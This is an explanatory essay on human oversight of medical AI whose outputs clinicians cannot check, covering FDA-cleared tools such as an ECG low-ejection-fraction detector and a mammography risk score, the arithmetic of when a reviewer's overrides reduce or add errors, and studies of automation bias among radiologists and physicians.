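# Human oversight of medical AI when the clinician cannot check the output

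## What is a blind validator, and which medical AI produces one?

A blind validator is a person who must approve or reject an AI system's output but can neither follow how the system reached it nor find out, in time to act, whether it is right. The term is not established in medicine, law or computer science. It describes a clinician's position when software detects something in a scan or tracing that no human reader can see, but the rules for using the software still require a clinician's approval.

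Early medical AI rarely put anyone in that position. Programs such as MYCIN, from the early 1970s, ran on if-then rules that experts had written, and a doctor who doubted a conclusion could read the steps that led to it. Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, trace how machine learning replaced such programs after hand-written rules had failed on complex problems. A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to a large number of past cases. In a deep neural network, a common kind for images and signals, the function has so many interacting parts that people may be unable to understand the reason for even a correct prediction. Such a system is a black box, meaning that its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, however well researchers have measured its accuracy. Quinn and colleagues call this opacity intrinsic and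 distinguish it from extrinsic opacity, where, for example, a company keeps the workings secret, though the effect on the doctor is much the same.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (Toro-Tobon et al., *Clinician in the loop*, *The BMJ*, 2026). According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), this changes the clinician's job from working out a diagnosis or writing a letter from scratch to accepting, rejecting or revising one they are given. How much is left to review varies a good deal. The Shared CAIRE project in Britain studied tools that only highlight information, tools that recommend a course of action, and tools that deal with the patient directly, outside the consulting room, and leave the clinician to approve or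 veto the decision afterwards.

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as a blind validator must. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* reports that in radiology this mostly means radiologists read and edit the software's findings before they enter the patient's record. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, software might book patients for follow-up scans while a nurse checks the day's list and cancels an occasional booking. A few devices issue their results without any clinician's review.

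### Not knowing how, and not knowing whether

Interpreting an AI's output means following how the system reached it, while verifying it means finding out whether it is true. Discussions of medical AI often treat difficulty with either as the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review, says that black-box recommendations are "not always easy for clinicians to interpret or verify", and treats both difficulties as a lack of transparency.

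A doctor can sometimes check software's output without understanding how the software produced it, and vice versa. She may have no idea why software marked a spot on a video image but still see for herself that there is a growth under the mark. The reverse happens with older risk calculators, which estimate a woman's chance of breast cancer from facts such as her age and family history. A doctor could follow every step of the arithmetic and still be unable to tell whether this particular woman will fall ill.

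Seeing how a model reached its output sometimes exposes a mistake. Quinn and colleagues retell the case of a model for patients with lung infections that rated people with asthma as low risk. Those patients had done well in the data because hospitals had treated them intensively, but the model had no information about the treatment. Anyone who could read the rule "asthma lowers the risk" would have rejected it. A reviewer can therefore catch an error either by interpreting the model or by checking its output directly, and is blind only when she can do neither.

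Measured accuracy does not make either of them transparent. From it, a reviewer can learn how often outputs are wrong across many patients, but not whether the output for the patient in front of her is wrong.

### Three grades of verifiability

An output is verifiable if the user can find out in time to act whether it is right, regardless of what she knows about how the system produced it. Three devices on the American market differ widely in how verifiable their outputs are.

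In a colonoscopy, a doctor threads a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. GI Genius, from the company Cosmo Artificial Intelligence, analyses the live video and marks anything that might be a polyp with a green square and a short, low sound. When the FDA first authorised the device, it left the clinician to decide whether the marked region contains a suspected lesion. She can check on the spot by bringing the camera closer or taking a tissue sample. In the main analysis of the Italian trial behind that authorisation, which covered 263 patients, doctors found a laboratory-confirmed adenoma (a precancerous growth) or cancer in 55.1% of patients examined with the device and 42.0% of those examined without it. Doctors using the device also took samples from slightly more lesions that turned out not to be adenomas. The latest version dates from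 30 May 2026 in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, which covers devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Even here, the doctor can check only the squares that appear. If she and the software both miss a polyp, nothing on the screen will alert her to it.

The left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A low LVEF can be a sign of developing heart failure. Doctors can measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, but many cases go undiagnosed because of the resources this takes, the trade publication MedTech Dive reports. The American company Anumana sells software that looks for an LVEF of 40% or less in ten seconds of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It returns "Low LVEF Detected", "Low LVEF Not Detected" or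 "Error". To check the result, a doctor needs another test, such as an echocardiogram.

Anumana's *510(k) Summary Low Ejection Fraction AI ECG Algorithm* (2023) reports a validation study on the records of 16,000 patients from four US health systems, each of whom had an echocardiogram within 30 days after the ECG. The software's own quality checks rejected 2,040 records. Of the remaining 13,960 patients, 1,096 (about 8%) had a low ejection fraction. The software flagged 84.5% of these patients (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 83.6% of the others (its specificity). Because low ejection fraction was uncommon in the sample, only 30.5% of the flags were correct, while a "not detected" result was correct 98.4% of the time. In total, the software produced roughly 3,040 flags, of which about 930 were true and 2,110 false, and it missed about 170 patients with a low ejection fraction.

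A cardiologist can do little to check a flag from Anumana's software by looking harder at the ECG tracing. Anumana used data from 93,722 patients, pairing each one's ECG with an echocardiogram. Viz HCM, the older device to which Anumana compared its own for the FDA, was instead trained on signs that cardiologists had identified on the ECG itself, which a second doctor can look for. Anumana's flag isn't tied to a visible sign and can appear on a tracing that looks normal to a specialist, so the cardiologist has to order an echocardiogram to check it.

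The software may also change while its three possible results stay the same. The FDA's July 2025 clearance letter covers a plan that lets Anumana release updated versions without a new application. Each new version must at least match the old one in sensitivity and specificity and improve on it in some respect, and the company must inform users.

Clinicians cannot check a Clairity Breast score before they make a decision based on it. The software, which the FDA authorised on 30 May 2025 under the name Allix5, takes an ordinary screening mammogram from a woman with no known cancer and returns the percentage probability that she has or will develop breast cancer within five years. Under the FDA's order, the radiologist finishes reading the mammogram before anyone considers the score, so a woman can have a normal mammogram and a high score. The company's announcement, carried by Applied Radiology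 as *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), attributes the score to subtle patterns that the human eye may not see. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has begun giving patients these scores, according to AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*.

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces on its *Allix5* page, describes a study of 77,511 mammograms from 44,112 patients. Its main measure was the AUC, roughly the probability that a woman who goes on to have cancer gets a higher score than a woman who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The device reached 0.70, and 0.66 when the FDA excluded women whose cancer the same round of screening had already found. That is modest, but it exceeded the study's target of 0.64, which it based on the performance of traditional risk models.

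Waiting five years would not show whether one woman's score was right, either. A score of 4% could be right or wrong whether or not she gets cancer. It estimates what share of women with similar mammograms will get cancer, so it can only be tested on a large group of them. Among the tenth of mammograms with the highest scores, again excluding cancers already present, the average prediction was 8.65% and the observed rate was 5.73%. The FDA thought this overestimate was unlikely to do much harm, because guidelines typically recommend extra screening or prevention from thresholds such as 1.7% or 3%, and it required a caution on scores above 5%. That is reasonable for the group, but the doctor still can't tell whether her patient's score is inflated, and she has to decide about additional imaging or preventive drugs now. She can also use a traditional calculator, but if the two estimates disagree,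 she has no way to check which is right.

All three authorisations are American. None of them gives a manufacturer the right to sell in the EU.

### The same software, blind and sighted users

The breast cancer score makes nearly every clinician who has to act on it a blind validator. The polyp marker does this to hardly any clinicians, at least when they are checking its marks. Whether the ECG software does depends on who is using it and where.

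Suppose a general practitioner sees a patient who has taken a cancer drug that can damage the heart, one of the patient groups for which the FDA cleared the device. The patient feels well and his tracing looks normal to her, but the software returns "Low LVEF Detected". She is a blind validator because she must decide whether to approve the result and act on it, and her practice has no ultrasound machine to check it. A cardiologist with an echocardiography machine in the next room would not be blind, even with no better understanding of the model, because she could check the result the same day. Anumana expects both kinds of user. Its intended settings include primary, urgent and emergency care where heart imaging "may not be available", so part of the product's purpose is to serve places where clinicians lack that check.

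A lack of time can prevent a clinician from checking the output, just as a lack of equipment can. A scan that comes after the treatment decision cannot inform it, and an available scan is little help to a doctor who has no time to arrange it. The review *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* points out that clinicians often make hundreds of decisions a day.

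The task also matters, specifically what the general practitioner's approval leads to. If it only sends the patient for an echocardiogram, and the scan comes soon, the scan will verify the flag, and a false one leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry. If she starts treatment because of the flag, or has to ration a few scanning slots among many flagged patients, she is deciding without that check. Her position is worst when the result is "Low LVEF Not Detected". She approves it, nobody orders a scan, and if the patient is one of the 170 or so, his weak heart goes unnoticed until it causes trouble.

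Anumana instructs clinicians to apply the software "jointly with clinician judgment". That judgement can add something in some patients. Breathlessness or swollen ankles would be independent evidence. A patient's history also helps a little. In the validation study, more than 35% of flags were right among patients with earlier heart failure or a heart attack, against 30.5% overall. Blindness therefore comes in degrees, and it is complete only when the doctor knows nothing about the patient that bears on the question.

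In that pure case, suppose doctors reviewed all 3,040 flags from the study and rejected one in ten. With nothing to guide them, they would reject true and false flags at the same rate, sparing about 210 people a needless scan and denying a scan to about 90 who needed it. The remaining flags would still be right 30.5% of the time, so the review would not have made the result any more reliable.

Four parties have a stake in that review. The *provider*, in EU law, is whoever develops an AI system and places it on the market; for a medical device this is normally the manufacturer, here Anumana. The *deployer* is the hospital or practice that uses the system under its own authority. The other two are the clinician, who signs, and the patient, whose care is affected. Two EU laws divide the duties among the first three. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements,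 including human oversight, for a class of high-risk systems that includes most AI medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sets the safety and performance requirements that devices, including software, must meet to be sold and used in the EU. The compliance guide *The EU AI Act* explains that the AI Act requires a healthcare facility to designate qualified staff to supervise each high-risk system, so a European hospital could formally appoint the blind validator to her role.

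### A clinician with a judgement of her own

Toro-Tobon and colleagues open their analysis with an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid gland by ultrasound and sees a nodule she takes for a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo needless and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right after she overrides it, the patient suffers from the delay and she faces liability for it.

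They argue that the "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe. This arrangement assumes that people already working at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, takes a similar view in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), where he writes that giving the physician final responsibility is a poor fit for modern medical technology. According to Michigan Law's summary of his argument, the clinicians who should oversee the AI are often unavailable, ineffective or both.

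The thyroid case is only an illustration, but the clinician in it is far from blind. The endocrinologist cannot see inside the software, but she has examined the nodule, formed a trained opinion and can order a biopsy. She may still defer to the software because agreeing is less work, or because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. A hospital could counter this by, for instance, reducing the paperwork for an override or supporting doctors who override in good faith. These measures would not help the general practitioner with the normal-looking ECG, because even if she could override any flag without penalty, she would have no reason to override this one rather than the next.

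## What makes human oversight meaningful?

Whether the general practitioner's review of a flag on a normal-looking ECG counts as oversight depends on what oversight is for. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and work out what a person would need to do that. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.

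### Conditions on the person

According to Sterz and colleagues, a human overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She has *causal power* if she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. If her stop button does nothing, or her workplace ignores her interventions by default, she has only what they call a pseudo-option. She has *epistemic access* if she knows enough about her situation to tell when a risk is arising and what would avert it. She has *self-control* if she can decide on an action and carry it through, which is hard when she is exhausted or her job is so dull that her mind wanders. She has *fitting intentions* if she wants to reduce the risk rather than, say, finish her work quickly. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

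The general practitioner can meet three of the four conditions. If she rejects "Low LVEF Detected", the patient gets no referral, so her veto is real. It would be a pseudo-option if the practice's software booked the scan anyway. She is rested and wants her patient to be well, but she lacks epistemic access. Though Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, knowing how often flags are right only supports a general rule, such as referring everyone the software flags. That rule may well be sensible, but she could have adopted it before seeing any patient.

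Several of the remedies that Sterz and colleagues list would not help the general practitioner. They expect training with examples of a system's errors to help people recognise such errors later, which works only if wrong outputs look different from right ones. They also suggest that overseers form their own judgement before seeing the output, but with tracings like this one, she would decide that the heart looks normal whether the flag was true or false. They warn that a duty to report each override can backfire, because people who believe they have no good explanation for an override may let the output stand, and a blind validator does in fact have no good explanation.

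Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed a similar list for medicine in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they require knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital could give a blind validator all four by training her on the software, allowing her twenty minutes per ECG, putting her authority in writing and installing a reject button that works. She still could not check the output, because the tracing would look normal to her.

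The clinician meets these conditions if they are read literally, because someone can know a system without knowing whether its latest output is right. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, calls the knowledge condition "epistemic capacity", which is stricter if it means the capacity to judge the output. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a framework for medical responsibility, adds information and independence to the conditions. A hospital that asked what information she has about a given output would find that she has too little to check it.

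### Control over the whole arrangement

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand that humans, not computers, stay in control of decisions to use lethal force with autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) objected that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They based their own theory on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they borrow. They set two conditions for meaningful control, which apply to the whole decision-making system, including the people and procedures around the software.

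The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The model that rated asthma patients as low risk failed in much the same way, by picking up the effects of past treatment. For the ECG software, the main evidence of tracking is the validation study against echocardiograms, and the general practitioner's signature adds nothing to that evidence.

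Their *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person accountable for its effects. This person need not be the operator. An ECG service whose validating clinician cannot check the output could therefore meet the condition if, for example, the hospital's safety lead knew the software's error rates, had chosen where to use it and accepted responsibility for that choice.

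The condition fails when one person understands the system's limits and a different person accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Likewise, nobody would satisfy the condition if engineers knew that most of a medical AI's flags were false while the doctors who signed off believed that most were true.

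Whether the general practitioner can satisfy this requirement herself depends on what it means to understand a system. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the framework deliberately leaves open whether this means knowing how the system typically behaves or knowing its inner logic. If knowing its behaviour is enough, she can qualify by reading the manufacturer's figures. If she must know its inner logic, no ordinary clinician qualifies, and it is doubtful that the engineers do either when the system is a deep neural network.

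On this account, the general practitioner can also act before the first patient arrives. Van den Hoven argued that a pilot must check in advance, or have others check, that he will be able to do what he ought to do in the cockpit. If he skips the check and the system later keeps him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for it. Similarly, a practice considering the ECG software should ask whether its doctors will be able to get an echocardiogram for a flagged patient. The general practitioner can ask this herself and object if the answer is no.

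### The arithmetic of a veto

For an output that is simply yes or no, one can calculate how much good a reviewer does. Let e be the AI's error rate. Let h be the reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, and f her *false-override rate*, the share of right outputs that she overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output makes it right, and overriding a right one makes it wrong. The errors left after review are those she missed plus those she created:

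e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if eh is greater than (1 − e)f, which means that

h/f > (1 − e)/e

If a medical AI has an error rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and 950 are right. A reviewer therefore reduces the number of errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. A reviewer who overrides 60% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the right ones corrects 30 errors, misses 20 and creates 19. This leaves 39 errors, a rate of 3.9%. A blind validator can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, so she overrides both at the same rate. If she overrides 10% of them, she corrects 5 errors and creates 95, and the error rate rises to 14%.

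| AI's error rate | h/f must exceed | Error rate after review with h = 60%, f = 2% | Error rate after blind review with h = f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.8% | 18% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.9% | 14% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.4% | 10.8% |

As the AI improves, a reviewer must be more accurate to be useful, because there are fewer wrong outputs to correct and more right ones to spoil. The sharper reviewer in the table reduces errors when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, breaks even at about 3.2%, and more than doubles the errors at 1%, even with her skill unchanged. In practice, her skill would probably decline too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant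 rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

A reviewer who exercises her own judgement can still increase errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes hypothetical software called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, compared with 80% for doctors. Suppose the diagnosis is a yes or no, and a doctor always substitutes her own. If her mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, she corrects 80% of its errors (h) and overturns 20% of its correct diagnoses (f). The ratio of h to f is 4, but it would have to exceed 9 for her review to reduce errors, so the error rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

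A hospital cannot learn much from counting overrides. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Those people could be right in anywhere from a third of cases, if they override only right outputs, to all of them, if they override exactly the wrong ones. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets, four of them medical, and found that people who disagreed with the AI rejected 80% of its wrong advice but also 66% of its right advice. They were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Given the mix of right and wrong advice in those disagreements, that ratio had to exceed about 1.6 for them to do better than always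 accepting the advice.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes the reviewer's task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI. A reviewer's *sensitivity* is how well she can detect errors, and her *response bias* is how readily she reports one given the same evidence.

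In the textbook version of the theory, each output seems wrong to her to some degree, and her impressions of wrong and right outputs form two overlapping bell curves. Her sensitivity is the distance between the curves. She overrides an output when it seems wrong enough to pass a threshold, so h is the part of the "wrong" curve beyond the threshold and f is the part of the "right" curve beyond it. For a blind validator the two curves coincide, so h equals f wherever she puts the threshold. Telling her to be more sceptical makes her override more right outputs along with more wrong ones.

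A reviewer who catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs can still help when the AI's error rate falls to 1%, provided she overrides only when she is nearly sure. Her rates imply that the curves describing her suspicion of correct and incorrect outputs are about 2.3 standard deviations apart, if they are normal and equally wide. Her best threshold then catches about a fifth of the errors and overturns fewer than one in a thousand correct outputs. This lowers the error rate from 1% to just under 0.9%, a small gain for the time it takes a doctor to review the outputs.

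*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides error detection into three steps: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must notice them, and she must interpret them correctly. A clearer screen can help her notice a cue, and training can help her interpret it. Neither would help the general practitioner, because the tracing gives her no cue.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

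The calculation so far weights all mistakes equally, but in medicine, accepting a wrong output and overturning a right one rarely do the same harm. If accepting a wrong output is k times as harmful, review helps when h/f exceeds (1 − e)/(ke). At an error rate of 5%, setting k = 10 lowers this threshold from 19 to 1.9.

In Anumana's study, "not detected" results were wrong 1.6% of the time. If all mistakes count equally, a doctor who overturns some of these results does more good than harm only if they are at least about 60 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one. But accepting a wrong result leaves a weak heart undiscovered, while overturning a right one leads to a needless scan. If the doctor considers missing a weak heart twenty times as bad as a needless scan, the required ratio falls to about 3.

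A simple count of errors gives an absurd result for the flags. Most of them are false, so a doctor who cannot check them would reduce the number of errors by discarding flags at random, and would reduce it most by discarding them all. No clinic should do this, because each true flag discarded would leave a patient with a weak heart unscanned. Keeping all the flags is better as long as one missed weak heart is worse than about 2.3 needless scans.

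A blind validator does best by overriding either none of the outputs or all of them, however harmful each kind of error is. Because h and f are equal, each extra override changes the expected harm by the same amount, so she gains nothing by choosing among outputs. If she should override none, her review is unnecessary. If she should override all, the practice should ignore that result or scan everyone who gets it. Either way, the practice can write the rule down in advance.

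### What a blind validator can still catch

The clinician's h and f are equal only for errors that leave no trace outside the model, and some errors do leave a trace. An ECG may carry the wrong patient's name. A nurse may have attached the electrodes to the wrong limbs, and the software's quality checks might miss the error. Clairity Breast is for women with no known cancer. A radiologist who sees that a patient is already being treated for breast cancer can reject the score as outside the device's intended purpose, the use for which the manufacturer offers it, without knowing how the model produced the score.

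There is some evidence that people can notice a model's errors without seeing how it works. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff followed the tool less often when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. However, they also had information from the call itself.

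Suppose that one in ten of an AI's errors comes from a mix-up, a bad input or misuse, and that the reviewer catches all of these and overrides nothing else. If the AI's error rate is 5%, her review lowers it to 4.5%. But if she also rejects 1% of the remaining outputs on a hunch, the error rate rises to 5.4%, which is higher than with no review.

The clinician can detect mix-ups and misuse but not the model's own errors, and a hospital could limit her oversight job to what she can detect. Much of that job doesn't need a doctor, because a barcode can match a tracing to a patient and a technician can spot a misplaced electrode.

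The question of what the patient wants is harder to hand over to the AI. An elderly man may have said he would refuse any treatment for his heart, and a woman may not want to know her five-year risk of cancer. Acting on a correct output can be wrong in such cases. A clinician who knows these wishes makes the arrangement between clinician and AI respond to the patient's reasons, which is part of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by "tracking".

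Yu argues that patients should know where AI enters their care, be able to decline or contest it, and be able to reach a clinician with the power to reverse its consequences. Yu adds that a right to refuse is only worth something if there is a reasonable alternative without the AI. A right to contest also depends on having an alternative. When a patient doubts an AI flag and asks for human review, the doctor can't tell whether the flag is right, so the patient needs an echocardiogram instead.

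### Is the oversight only symbolic?

In a *Lancet* Viewpoint of 6 June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop review of medical AI often becomes cursory approval, and that it works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) reproduces their summary, which gives three reasons based largely on social and political theory.

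One reason human oversight can fail to be meaningful is that clinicians work under constraints, such as time pressure, that prevent them from really questioning the output. More time would help the many clinicians who could check an output but don't, but it would not help a doctor who has only a normal-looking tracing to check it against. The argument applies to her only if a constraint is what keeps her from checking, as in a practice with no ultrasound machine. Abulibdeh and colleagues have such places in mind when they write about low-income and middle-income countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads and few diagnostic resources.

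They also argue that a model of oversight built around a single, neutral reviewer misses intersectional harms, which are harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. This is their strongest point, and it applies well beyond blind validators. Suppose the ECG software missed 31% of weak hearts among older women from one ethnic minority, twice its overall rate. A doctor with ten such patients a year would have about three missed cases instead of one or two. Even if she learned of them all, she couldn't tell the pattern from bad luck without pooled records. Scanning every patient would protect those ten women, but it would also make the software pointless.

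Their remaining reason is that AI can amplify existing inequities at unprecedented scale. This explains the consequences of failed oversight more than its causes. A widely used biased model would do much less harm if reviewers everywhere caught its errors.

A clinician's oversight is more than symbolic when she stops a cancer score because the patient already has cancer, but it is symbolic when she approves an output she can't check. Approving every such output may still be better than overriding some of them. At the error rates in the table, approving them all leaves the AI's errors unchanged, while occasionally overriding them to justify her role adds more errors.

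A doctor's approval can do harm when she cannot check the AI's output. People are more willing to accept AI when a human takes part, according to In-Mind, so patients may trust a DocBot diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, and assume that she could explain it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also warned against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for automated decisions generally (EDPS, 2025).

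Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one input among several in clinical deliberation, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and shifting liability from clinicians to institutions. Deliberation works best for outputs that colleagues can debate, and a five-year risk score gives them little to debate. The authority to suspend is more promising for outputs that no single doctor can check, because a committee can suspend a system based on pooled results without knowing which individual outputs were wrong.

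## Do clinicians catch the errors of an AI they cannot check?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports how 27 radiologists responded to wrong advice from a computer. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which records how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that they believed came from a new AI system, though the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

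| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct across the 40 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column weights the other two by the test's mix of 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The very experienced readers did about as well, and the others did worse. The inexperienced readers corrected about 20% of the wrong ratings and changed about 20% of the right ones to wrong ones. These readers could see the mammogram, yet a blind validator would do no worse. They may have rejected more than 20% of the wrong ratings, though, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader can replace one wrong rating with another.

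These figures don't carry over directly to a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that the supposed AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without one. If some of those were hard cases, the advice did not cause every mistake.

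*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* gives the usual names for the two kinds of mistake that automation bias can produce. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine did not prompt her. People can make both kinds of error with human advisers too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Following an adviser who is usually right saves effort and usually works, which may be why the habit is hard to break.

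Doctors have caught more of a computer's errors in ordinary care, at least where the error was visible. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians caught the error in about 75% of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. A doctor can see on the tracing whether the beats are irregular. The general practitioner with a "Low LVEF Detected" result has the same kind of tracing, but she cannot see from it whether the heart is weak.

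### When the AI misses a cancer

The 2023 mammography experiment used invented advice. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a commercial product, Lunit, to study what happens when AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking also recorded slightly fewer fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, when they read these cases with AI.

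The readers became better at dismissing false alarms. On 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone. Only two did so with the AI, even though it had placed three marks on the image, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

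The researchers concluded that manufacturers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark. Showing more marks could do that, but reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. The study was small, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, a far larger share than readers would see at work. Still, the readers were skilled and had shown six weeks earlier that they could see most of the cancers.

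*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave better protection against AI errors. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans in one group as normal. When the AI raised false alarms on those scans, they rated only 23% as normal. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal with or without the AI. They could recognise the marked spot as a harmless variation in the artery.

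### Wrong advice from a language model

Training doctors to be critical of AI did not protect them from its errors in a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

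Physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than these average differences, because half the cases contained no deliberate error and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

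Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course did any good. The trial also had no group that worked without AI. It therefore shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better with none.

In 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95%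 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light gives clinicians who cannot check an output some evidence about that particular output. From the benchmark figure, the physicians could judge only how much to trust ChatGPT in general. The trial does not show how much each part contributed to the gain. The design also favoured the traffic light, because the researchers planted the errors in one model's advice and the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. When a model makes an error on its own, others trained on similar material may make the same error, and the light would then be green.

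### Clinician with AI against AI alone

Doctors can also disregard good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. According to Sánchez's account of the results, the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

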